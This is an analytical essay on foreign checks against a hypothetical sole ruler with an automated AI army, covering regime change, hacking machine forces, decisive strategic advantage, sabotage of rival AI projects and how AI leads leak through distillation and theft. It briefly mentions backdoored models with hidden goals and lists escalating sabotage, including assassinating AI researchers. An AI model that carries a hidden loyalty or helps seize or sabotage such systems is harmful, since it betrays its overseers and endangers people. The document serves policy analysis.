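A state that wants to remove a ruler has to consider the harm a war could do. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, partly to topple its leaders. Iran was much weaker than its attackers, but it closed the Strait of Hormuz, on which much of the world's oil trade depends. Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* (2026) put the resulting oil price at more than $126. The neighbours of a ruler with a large automated army would know that she could probably do more damage than that.

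Removing a government can also cause problems afterward. In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Alexander Downes compiled every case from the past two centuries in which one state imposed regime change on another. He found that these interventions made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely, and did not make conflict between the two states less likely. Downes and O'Rourke had already found in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016) that imposed regime change damages relations between the two states more often than it improves them.

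Downes gives two main reasons. First, when an invader breaks up the defeated army, its soldiers disperse into the countryside and often become the core of an insurgency, as happened in Iraq and Afghanistan. Second, the leader whom the foreign state installs has to please both that state and his own people. If he serves the foreign state, his people may overthrow him, and if he serves his people, he angers the state that protects him. By Downes and O'Rourke's count, nearly half of these leaders are later removed by force.

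Both problems might shrink if machines did the fighting. Defeated robots would not go home and start an insurgency, as defeated soldiers can. A new leader with an obedient automated army would have much less reason to fear his own people, so he could serve the foreign state alone. Intervention might then bring a powerful state a stable and cooperative client instead of years of trouble. If so, rulers like Maren would face more danger from abroad than past dictators did, though their people might only exchange one sole ruler for another. Downes's cases all involve human armies, so they are not evidence about automated ones.

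The dangers Downes describes also do not protect a ruler who has already fallen. A reply to him in Boston Review argued that his evidence should lower expectations about building a new regime, but does not rule out the need to remove an old one from time to time. An intervening state may not care much about what comes next. In E-International Relations' *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that imposing a new regime keeps the peace after a war more reliably than sending peacekeepers. He saw a serious drawback in doing so by war, which often breaks the power of the defeated state. Afghanistan and Iraq had many problems, he noted, but neither would attack its neighbours soon. A rival AI power that wanted only to be safe from Maren could accept leaving the country in ruins.

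### Why a leading AI state would alarm its rivals more

Past interventions may be a poor guide to how states would treat a much more dangerous ruler. If a coup in the leading AI country could end in control of the rest of the world, as Forethought fears, its rivals would have far more at stake than when they tolerate a dictator who robs his own people. They could not wait to see what this ruler would do, and they might accept a high risk of war to stop her.

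But the same advantage also makes the ruler hard to stop. Downes observed that the governments easiest to overthrow are those of weak states that pose little threat (Responsible Statecraft, *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash*, 2021). Advanced AI would probably strengthen this pattern. Maren, who is a year behind the frontier, has neighbours who could defeat her but may not bother. A sole ruler of the United States would frighten other countries, but none of them has enough computing power to match hers.

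The ruler most exposed to a foreign check may therefore be one with enough AI to frighten the strongest states but too little to deter them. The danger would be greatest while this ruler is still catching up, because a rival that expects to be weaker later has a reason to act early.

A foreign threat can also help a ruler. It gives the head of state a reason to demand emergency powers and deploy obedient machines quickly, as in Forethought's scenario of the robots bought during a confrontation. The war with Iran had some of this effect. Ali (2026), in *How is the Iranian regime still standing?*, describes how the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, gained influence at the expense of civilian and clerical institutions. Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) reported in June that dissidents faced renewed repression. But the war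 did not produce one-person rule. Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died in the first strikes. His son and successor, Mojtaba, has not appeared in public since taking office, and War on the Rocks' *Tehran is a Different Beast Now* (2026), by a former CIA analyst, argues that power moved towards the military hardliners around him. The attack seems to have made the regime harsher while weakening its leader's position.

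### Open force

Four of the six overt American attempts in O'Rourke's data replaced the target government. Six cases are too few to rely on, and states usually choose open force when they expect it to work. Invasions of small countries such as Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 are weak evidence of how an attack on a large one would go.

Downes and O'Rourke wrote in October 2025 that threats of force had driven leaders out only in tiny states facing a great power that could overrun them, as when Stalin threatened the three Baltic countries in 1940. They added that the United States had never ousted a foreign leader through air power alone. Heads of state are hard to find, officers rarely stage a coup while fighting a foreign enemy, and civilians struggle to organise under bombing.

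Within three months of the article, American forces seized Maduro in an operation that lasted only a few hours, according to The Loop's *Regime change in Venezuela*. The strikes that killed Khamenei came in February. In both countries the regime outlasted the leader. Corrales (2026) wrote in *Venezuela Needs Regime Change* that the United States had "removed the dictator but kept the dictatorship." Iran appointed a new supreme leader and replaced its dead commanders.

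These two cases matter more for one-person rule than for ordinary dictatorship, because removing the ruler ends one-person rule. A count like Svolik's, which tracks leaders rather than regimes, would presumably record both as foreign removals. His data contain 16 such removals in 63 years, about one every four years, and now there have been two in about two months. Two months is too short to establish a new rate, but these cases suggest that the old yearly risk of 0.35% may be too low, even for rulers with human armies.

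Maren's regime would be in a worse position after such an attack than Venezuela's or Iran's. Venezuela had a vice president who could take over, and Iran had institutions that could choose a successor. Maren can name an heir whom her machines will obey after her death, but the heir would then have a strong interest in her dying. If she names nobody, a foreign state knows that killing her would leave the machines with no commander. She might try to deter an attack by ordering the machines to retaliate if she dies. Whether other states believed the threat would depend on how well they understood her machines.

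Lanchester's rule also gives a rough idea of what a full war would cost her neighbour, whose strength is 400 million to her 100 million. In a fight to the finish the neighbour is left with the difference, 300 million, in machines of quality 4:

4 × N² = 300 million, so N ≈ 8,660

A foreign government that sent robots into Maren's country would lose about 1,340 machines and no soldiers. It might well accept that loss even if it would never send 1,340 of its young people to die there.

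Maren can protect herself by building more machines. With 20,000, her strength would also be 400 million, because doubling the number of machines makes up for a fourfold difference in quality. This suggests that a ruler with a large industrial economy could stay safe from invasion with AI somewhat worse than the best, but a ruler of a small country could not.

### Covert help to opponents

States that try to overthrow a foreign government mostly do so in secret. O'Rourke argues that secrecy lowers the chance of success moderately but the cost dramatically, so leaders try even when they expect to fail. Of the 64 covert American attempts, 25 (39%) brought a US-backed government to power and the rest failed.

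Success rates varied widely around this average. The first eighteen attempts against governments that the United States already saw as serious enemies all relied on supporting dissidents, and all failed. The first success of this kind came in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops left in 1989 and American-backed rebels took Kabul in 1992. Attempts to prevent a possible future threat, or to keep control of a region, succeeded about half the time. Success was most likely against weak states that were both democracies and American allies, which suggests that a secret operation can do more harm to a friendly democracy than to a hostile dictatorship.

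Support for foreign dissidents toppled the target in only about 10% of cases, and the United States repeatedly failed when it tried to kill foreign leaders, most famously Fidel Castro. Coups worked better, as in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. But a coup needs officers, and Maren has machines instead, so foreign states would be left with the tactics that usually fail. In 2020 about 60 Venezuelan dissidents and a few American contractors tried to land by sea and capture Maduro, and his security forces quickly intercepted them.

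Suppose a foreign state's covert attempts to remove Maren were the only danger to her from abroad. To give her a 3.5% yearly risk of removal, ten times the historical figure, the state would need to make an attempt about every eleven years if 39% succeeded, or about every three years if only 10% did. The United States averaged one and a half covert attempts a year during the Cold War, but these were spread over the whole world, so one every three years against a single small country would be an unusual effort.

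The success rates may understate or overstate the chance of removing a ruler who holds power through AI. O'Rourke counted an operation as a success only when the American-backed side took power, which excludes some operations that removed a ruler. In the Dominican Republic in 1961, for example, a US-backed coup unintentionally led to the assassination of the dictator Rafael Trujillo, but his son took over instead of the plotters. The rates may be too high because American officials chose targets where they saw some chance of success, and a ruler whose army cannot defect is harder to remove than most of those targets.

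Failed attempts to overthrow a government also make matters worse. Rovner and colleagues report O'Rourke's finding that governments that survived such an attempt were considerably more likely to get into a military dispute with the United States over the next decade. Civil war and mass killing also became more likely in the target countries. A state that borders a country with an automated army has to weigh these risks before it helps the ruler's enemies.

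### Giving opponents stronger AI

Rival AI powers could help Maren's opponents in a way Cold War governments could not, by giving them a far better model than hers. But rebels with 500 captured robots would not win with better software alone. They would need thousands more robots, and smuggling those across a border is much harder than copying a file.

But Maren's opponents would not need to run the model themselves, because a foreign government could run a million copies in its own data centres and let the rebels use them through satellite links. Her monopoly on hardware would then no longer matter for any task that needs thinking rather than force. Machines that her police cannot seize could give the rebels expert planning, propaganda tailored to each listener, and advice on avoiding her surveillance. She could jam the links and hunt for the terminals, though she would probably miss some.

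This help would matter most early on, while the country still depends on human workers and officials whom the rebels can persuade to stop working. Once machines run the economy, even excellent propaganda reaches people who have little power to act on it.

The foreign government would also have reasons to withhold its best AI. A recipient might let a competitor steal it, or might use it to become the next sole ruler. A government that wants a friendly replacement for Maren may accept the second outcome, so foreign help might not restore shared government.

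### Attacking the machines

Foreign AI is probably most dangerous to a ruler when it attacks the automated forces themselves. To turn a human army, a foreign government has to win over officers one at a time. Any of them may report the approach, and an officer who agrees brings only the people who will follow him. Soldiers can also desert together, though, once enough of them expect the regime to lose. Machines don't take bribes or desert because the regime seems to be losing, but copies of the same software share the same flaws, so an attack that works on one machine may work on all of them at once.

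Keeping the machines off public networks helps, but somebody still has to supply and update the software. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Maren is especially exposed because she uses a model that a foreign company trained and published, and she cannot be sure what the company put into it. Her rivals can also download the model and look for its weaknesses for as long as they like, while she has no copy of theirs.

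An attacker who broke into the control systems of Maren's army might only be able to switch the machines off. A human army can still fight with rifles when its radios fail, but Maren's machines could not fight until she repaired them. A few hundred armed people could take the capital in the meantime. The foreign state would therefore need a force ready to move at that moment, and it might get only one chance, since an attack would reveal the flaw it used.

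It would be worse for Maren if the attacker could take over her machines. Her obvious defence is to divide her army among several software systems that have nothing in common. Suppose she divides 10,000 machines equally among them, and foreign hackers have a 10% chance each year of taking over any one system. Stolen machines run the foreign software and fight with a quality of 4, while hers still have a quality of 1. The table shows how many systems the hackers need to match or beat the rest of her army under Lanchester's rule.

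| Separate systems in the army | Systems the hackers need | Yearly chance of getting at least that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 4 | 1% |

Running the army on three AI systems would be less safe for the ruler than running it on one. Hackers would have three chances to steal a third of the army, and that third, with its better software, would exactly match the remaining two thirds. Five systems would be hardly safer than one. She is clearly better off only with many, and then she has to find many developers she can trust. Independent developers could also deny her sole control of the army, which is why Forethought wants armies to use them. If she avoided this problem by having a single AI write all ten systems, they might share flaws, and the low figure in the last row would no longer apply.

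The 10% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure, because no country has such an army. It would depend partly on how far ahead the attacker's AI is, since the ruler's own AI would be searching for the same flaws to repair them, and might find them first if it were as good as anyone's. The argument that a ruler needs AI nearly equal to foreign AI is therefore stronger here than in a battle, where Maren could make up for worse software by building more machines.

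A foreign state that found a way in might also keep it as a threat, telling Maren that it could stop her army at any time and then dictating her foreign policy. She would still have one-person rule by definition, because nobody inside her country could overrule her, but she could govern only as long as the foreign state allowed it.

### Which rulers the check reaches

Weak rulers who have quarrelled with an AI power and have no other power to protect them are the most exposed to removal from abroad. Past targets of imposed regime change fit this description. Scoop's *Overthrowing Governments Is A Giant Failure*, drawing on Downes's data, lists Honduras as the most frequent target, with eight cases, followed by Afghanistan with six. The United States intervened most often, with 33 cases, ahead of Britain and the Soviet Union with 16 each. A national monopoly on advanced AI would not make such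 a ruler safe, though foreign governments might ignore her for years if she caused no trouble.

A weak ruler allied with an AI power is much safer from that power's rivals. During the Cold War, the United States avoided open attacks on Moscow's allies partly because they could have led to nuclear war, and its covert efforts against them almost always failed. The danger comes from the protector, which has the best access to the ruler's machines, especially if its companies supplied them. The United States, for example, encouraged the 1963 coup that overthrew its ally Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam.

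A strong state that is hostile to the leading AI power but behind it in AI has the most reason to fear a deliberate attack. Its ruler would probably need AI close to the frontier to protect an automated army from intruders, and enough industry to deter invasion. This falls well short of a worldwide monopoly, because the ruler needs only to deter attack, not to dominate every other state.

Foreign rivals would have more reason to act against a sole ruler of the leading AI country than against any other sole ruler, but less ability to do so. They could still cause great damage, and the ruler would have to worry about hidden flaws like anyone else. But no state could win a war against this ruler and lose only machines, as Maren's neighbour could against her. The ruler's security would depend on how long the lead lasted, because a rival that caught up would also be able to act.

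## What an advantage over every other country would take

Foreign powers could not check a ruler with a decisive strategic advantage, because that ruler could defeat all of them. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014). He was thinking of an AI project far ahead of all others, but the advantage could come from any source of power.

A decisive strategic advantage could lead to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the major features of the world it governs. It need not be a person, since a democratic world government would also be a singleton. The sole ruler of one country has already dealt with the internal threats, and a decisive strategic advantage would let that ruler deal with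 the external ones too.

A ruler who has this advantage can end the foreign check by using it, but might not do so. Until the ruler acts, or other states decide that resistance is hopeless, those states can still spy, plot and break into computers. They also keep some way to act against a ruler who falls short of the advantage.

| Position | What its holder can do | Example | Can foreign states still act against the holder? |
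|---|---|---|---|
| Local dominance | Defeat any challenger at home | President Maren | Yes |
| Strongest state | Win most wars against a single opponent | The United States in 2003 | Yes |
| Sole possession of a technology | Use something nobody else has | The United States, 1945 to 1949 | Yes |
| Power to destroy | Kill most of another country's people | Russia today | Yes, by retaliating |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Impose its will on every other state | None so far | Only until the holder stops them |

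The strongest state in the world can fail to control a weak one. Mateusz, who wrote about the AI race for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the United States failed to get the government it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, though it was far stronger than its opponents in all three. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have stone-age tools and have repeatedly driven off outsiders. He admits that this example is weak because outsiders have little to gain there.

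Mateusz asked whether the United States could impose its values on other countries in a morally acceptable way. A ruler who did not care how many foreigners died would need a smaller advantage. But governing people still takes more power than killing them. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating other countries may take a much larger advantage than destroying them, and that the advantage needed changes over time, because a technology that could have won the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

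### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945 to August 1949. Those years are probably the best historical test of whether sole possession of a weapon gives a country control over others.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States something to bargain with. In 1946 it offered to hand control of atomic energy to an international authority, provided that no country could veto the punishment of violators. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Stalin saw that the West could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and the plan collapsed. The bomb may also have limited what he dared to do. When Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in June 1948, they left the Western supply planes mostly alone. But the monopoly did not stop him from ordering the blockade, or stop Czechoslovakia's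 communists from taking over their country four months earlier.

The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had few bombs. It had the parts for about nine in the summer of 1946 and about 50 in the summer of 1948, and only some 30 bombers could carry them. More bombs might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attacks to kill about 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, but not to force a surrender, and it doubted that they would critically weaken the leadership's hold on the Soviet people. The Soviet Union had lost roughly ten times as many people in the war against Germany, and its government had survived.

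Bostrom has suggested that the United States might still have turned its nuclear monopoly into a singleton by building a large arsenal quickly and then threatening to attack any country that started a nuclear programme of its own. It would have had to find those programmes first. In September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, American intelligence still estimated that the test would most likely happen in mid-1953.

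Advanced AI could help a ruler in ways the bomb could not. Automated forces could occupy and police a conquered country, which Harmon's committee thought bombing would not achieve. AI that was good at hacking might find and disable a rival's secret project. AI can also help design better AI, so the leading country might pull further ahead.

The world is also harder to dominate than it was in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A sole ruler of the United States would face eight other countries that have them.

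### How far ahead the ruler would have to be

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that a state with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. They call this a strategic monopoly, which goes beyond subnuclear dominance, their term for a commanding lead in non-nuclear weapons. The comparison with the Conquistadors leaves out some of Cortés's advantages, including tens of thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

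Lanchester's rule, under which a force's strength is its quality times the square of its numbers, gives a rough estimate of the lead in ordinary weapons the ruler would need. Suppose the ruler's country has a quarter of the world's armed machines and three rival powers have a quarter each. If the rivals fight together, they have three times as many machines, so the ruler's must be nine times as good to match them. If the ruler can fight the rivals one after another, the machines need to be only three times as good. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stay together. This calculation leaves out nuclear weapons and any machines the two sides build during the war.

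A lead of that size would probably have to come from AI that improves itself. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an intelligence recursion, meaning AI research that machines do without human involvement. They think a country that got there first might leave its rivals far behind. Mateusz replies that nobody knows what such a process requires or what its limits are, so the ruler cannot count on it. How long rivals would take to copy the leader is also uncertain.

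### Turning better AI into better weapons

A country can't win a war with better AI until people build something with it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build the factories and then teach an army to use the drones. Each step involves thousands of small decisions, and the people who make them disagree and withhold information from one another. Fearon expects delays between idea and use almost every time, which would give rivals time to respond.

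Hendrycks and Khoja think any particular weapon matters less than how quickly a country can develop and field new ones. If one country's AI scientists can do this faster than anyone else, its rivals will still be countering one weapon when the next arrives.

One-person rule would remove some of the delays Fearon has in mind. A ruler whose officials, engineers and soldiers are machines would not have to settle disputes between the army and the navy or wait for a legislature to approve funding. Factories would still take time to build and prototypes would still fail, but such a ruler might do better than a democracy with equally good AI. The ruler would, however, already have to rule alone and have a largely automated economy.

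Fearon also expects AI to favour the defender in ground wars, because attackers must cross open ground, which better surveillance and targeting make more dangerous. He allows one exception, in which only one side has AI that can find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications. That side could gain a great deal, at least for a time, but he does not know whether this scenario is realistic.

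### Weapons the ruler cannot find

Nuclear weapons are the most serious objection to the claim that AI could bring control of the world. Fearon argues that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy another country's cities without first defeating its army. Such a state is dangerous to invade however good the invader's drones are. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

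A ruler could escape this only with an attack that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. States hide their weapons on submarines and on trucks that keep moving, and they can add cheap decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Baikal and China could keep them in Lake Qinghai. If a missile shield worked, an enemy could smuggle bombs into the ruler's cities in advance. The ruler could also never rehearse the attack against the real target.

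Some arithmetic shows how demanding the task is. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the ruler's attack has a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all of them is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

and on average three get through. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the attack would have to fail against fewer than one warhead in 2,800. The calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails separately, which might not be true. A single flaw in the rival's command system could silence all 300 at once, and the size of the arsenal would then be no protection. Fearon's answer is that states can cut these systems off from outside networks much more carefully than they do now. He adds that disabling communications would only work for a while, so the ruler would have to follow up with physical attacks or a change of government.

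He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He objects that if people may credit AI with any power the laws of physics allow, no policy can meet the threat and discussion becomes pointless. This is a fair criticism of the debate, but it does not show that such powers are impossible, and a ruler with the only superintelligence would be looking for methods that nobody had thought to guard against.

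Fearon's argument is stronger for the next decade or so than for the indefinite future, because it depends on rivals having the time and competence to hide new weapons as fast as the ruler finds old ones. If he is right, a ruler could lead the world in AI and still be unable to take over a nuclear-armed state. By the same logic, other states could not safely invade a country whose sole ruler had nuclear weapons.

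### Whether the ruler would use it

Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive strike on the Soviet Union. American officials considered preventive war and rejected it.

According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom argues that an AI might be less restrained than people in exploiting a decisive strategic advantage, because many of the things that stop people would not apply to it. For instance, people do not like to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. A sole ruler would share that reluctance and would have more to lose than most people. But the ruler would not need the agreement of voters, a cabinet or generals, or soldiers willing to occupy a foreign country, so this personal reluctance would be the only restraint left.

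It also matters how much a state would lose by using its advantage. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, which makes a state almost certain to get its way, from an "overwhelming" one, which lets it get its way while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might still lose a few cities, and it might prefer trading with a rival to conquering it. Its ruler could reasonably leave other countries alone for years. Those countries would be safe only as long as the ruler held back, and they might not trust the ruler to do so.

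### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that expects sabotage should see little point in trying for a monopoly, so the threat alone might deter it.

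Sabotage can start small. Delaney lists possible steps in order of severity:

- cyberattacks on data centres and training runs
- covert physical sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
- assassinations of leading AI researchers
- missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
- nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure, or nuclear explosions at high altitude that wreck electronics across a continent

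Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next. A rival only has to keep one project from finishing, not win a war or destroy the leader's army. This is easier than most of what a foreign state might try against an established ruler. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that security at most AI laboratories is lax.

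For the threat to work, rivals must detect the project in time to stop it and be able to damage it badly, and the leader must prefer backing down to fighting a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this arrangement more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on ways to inspect them and telling one another in advance which activities would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name the intelligence recursion as the clearest example of these activities.

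If AI improves very quickly, rivals may learn of the danger too late, but if it improves slowly, they can keep up, and nobody gains an advantage worth sabotaging. Delaney thinks a rise to superintelligence over months or years would probably leave China enough time to notice an American project and respond.

He also estimates a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it will then carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The product is about 25%. These figures are personal judgments, and he accepts that the claims are not fully independent. A six-month delay is also much less than permanently denying the United States a monopoly.

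A sole ruler of the United States would change all three numbers. Delaney thinks Washington would back down partly because its government answers to a public that does not want a nuclear war, whereas a sole ruler answers to nobody. Rivals would probably also be more frightened of a sole ruler and readier to act. If the figures became 90%, 80% and 30%, the product would be about 22%, close to Delaney's, but war would make up much more of the remaining 78%.

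### Objections to sabotage as a deterrent

Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation, argued with two colleagues in 2025 that the threat behind mutual assured AI malfunction, to attack a rival's AI sites before it reaches superintelligence, is not credible. He restated the case in early 2026. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He adds that there is no obvious point on the way to superintelligence at which to attack, and that a country that got there first could block the attack. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas mutual assured AI malfunction calls for striking first.

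Rivals might also misread what they see. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can count chips and data centres but cannot easily see a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that watches only hardware could miss the project that matters, or attack a country that was only building a cloud-computing service.

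Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself, and that states would spy on and sabotage one another even if no one had named the practice. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact threshold. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. This is a good answer to the complaint about thresholds, but the problem of bad information is harder, because vague threats are safest when both sides can see roughly what the other is doing.

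Two proposals from 2026 would rely on resilience instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, while each stays close enough to the frontier and protects itself well enough that the other could not overwhelm it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise advise the United States to harden its AI industry and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race. Both proposals would also protect a country whose own leader became a sole ruler, which would weaken foreign checks on that ruler. Mazarr's proposal depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps. If a large lead could open up suddenly, a promise of restraint would do little to protect the country that had fallen behind.

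Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, explains that sabotage might happen even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, because leaders act on what they believe about AI. A state convinced that a rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation might attack to prevent it, even though the rival could never have done so.

### Whom the sabotage would protect

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state with a strategic monopoly could use AI surveillance to build an "unshakable totalitarian regime." They propose threatening any state that tries to gain such a monopoly. This would protect other countries from that regime, but a ruler can oppress people at home without a strategic monopoly.

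President Maren, with her year-old model, would not give a foreign state this reason to attack her data centres, because she is not trying to build superintelligence and her machines threaten nobody outside the country. A ruler needs much weaker AI to replace police and officials than to disarm every nuclear power, so a ban on AI that could disarm nuclear powers would still allow AI that could replace police and officials. Two countries could each have a sole ruler and still deter each other. Agreeing to such a ban might even make both rulers safer, since each would have a partner abroad who wanted a predictable government to deal with.

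Sabotage could still weaken a ruler's control at home if the police and administration run in the same data centres as the country's most advanced AI, because rivals who can disable the research can then disable the government too. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to stay open to attack, and a ruler who went along with this would let foreign states threaten the systems that keep the ruler in power. The ruler could avoid this by keeping the domestic systems on separate, well-protected hardware, which would only need to be good enough for governing.

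## How long a lead in AI lasts once rivals can copy

A ruler trying to dominate every other country would have to stay far ahead until all of them were under control, while they tried to copy whatever had produced the lead. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, even though building an atomic bomb takes uranium, reactors and large factories, whereas an AI model is a file that a rival can copy.

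### Time, capability and computing power

People usually measure a lead in AI in months. If China is seven months behind the United States, its best model today is about as good as the best American model of seven months ago. A lead can also be measured in capability (how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment) or in computing power (how much more hardware the leader has to train and run AI).

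These measures can disagree, and even the number of months can depend on the method. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one score, gives it 151.6 points. GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, has 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, has 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind if the lag is counted from the model it had passed, or five months behind if it is counted from the one it had not. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and Kimi's distance from the best model grew from about six points to almost eight. The gap in months stayed the same, because Kimi's position relative to the older models had not changed. Neither release changed the lead in computing power, which depends on chips.

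New models arrive in jumps, so scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth line through each side's releases and measure the distance between the lines. The essay also distinguishes the backward gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from the forward gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal as long as both sides progress at the same speed. If the leader speeds up, only the forward gap grows at once. A ruler who fears foreign rivals should care about the forward gap, but nearly all published figures give the backward gap, because the forward gap depends on progress that hasn't happened yet.

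### How AI reaches rivals

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and faces less wind. They copy in several ways, and a ruler with full control of a country's companies, borders and networks could stop some but not all of them.

Researchers describe promising methods in papers and blog posts. A ruler could easily stop this overnight, but anything already published would stay public.

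Open-weight release is harder to contain, because nobody can undo it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once a model is out, people can strip its safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is watching. A ruler could ban new releases at home but not in other countries, and most of China's leading AI companies publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. With these models, even a poor country can have AI only some months behind the frontier, if it can get the hardware to run it.

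Rivals can also train on a model's outputs, which developers call distillation. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a developer asks one model questions that target particular skills and trains another on the answers. Many companies legitimately distill their own models, but Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had caught three Chinese companies using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, in violation of its terms of service. ChinaTalk reports that a single campaign by Alibaba had reached 151 million exchanges by September.

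Anthropic and OpenAI now hide most of their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Anthropic says its own early evidence suggests that this and other defences have cut what copiers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers already offer access to the models through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' exchanges as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a model that edits files on a customer's computer has to show the customer what it does. A copier can then run the code to see whether it works.

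A sole ruler could close this channel by barring foreigners from using the best models, as the US Commerce Department briefly did in June 2026. A company competing for customers would not choose to give up those foreign sales, but a ruler who wanted power more than revenue might.

A rival that steals the model gets all of its abilities at once. A model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But the thief gets only one version, which becomes outdated as the leader builds better ones, and still needs data centres to run it. The ruler could keep the best model at a few guarded sites with no outside connections. But using that model to run an army, a police force and an administration would mean putting copies in many places, including machines that an enemy could capture. So the ruler would probably have to guard the best model closely and govern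 with a weaker one.

Spies and departing staff can take what they know to rivals. To limit this, a ruler could close the borders, watch researchers and, once AI did the research, employ very few of them. Until AI can do the research, closing the borders might hurt the leader more than its rivals. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese talent made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. So far, the movement of researchers between countries has mostly helped the leader.

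Rivals can also wait for prices to fall. Leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and for practice environments, in which an AI learns a task by trial and error. Months later, sellers offer the same products to more buyers at far lower prices. A ruler could stop domestic sellers from exporting them, but could not stop foreign sellers.

No ruler can stop rivals from making the same discoveries independently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. One reason may be what the newsletter calls a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put much more effort into something once another laboratory has shown it can be done. A ruler could avoid giving this hint by never letting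 anyone see the AI, but using it against other countries would show them what it could do.

### How far behind the others are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tests Chinese models against American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists Epoch's measurements of the gap between open models, whose parameters the developer publishes, and closed models, whose parameters it keeps private. UK AISI makes the same comparison for hacking.

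| Who measured | What the measure covers | When | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, many kinds of test | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight against closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
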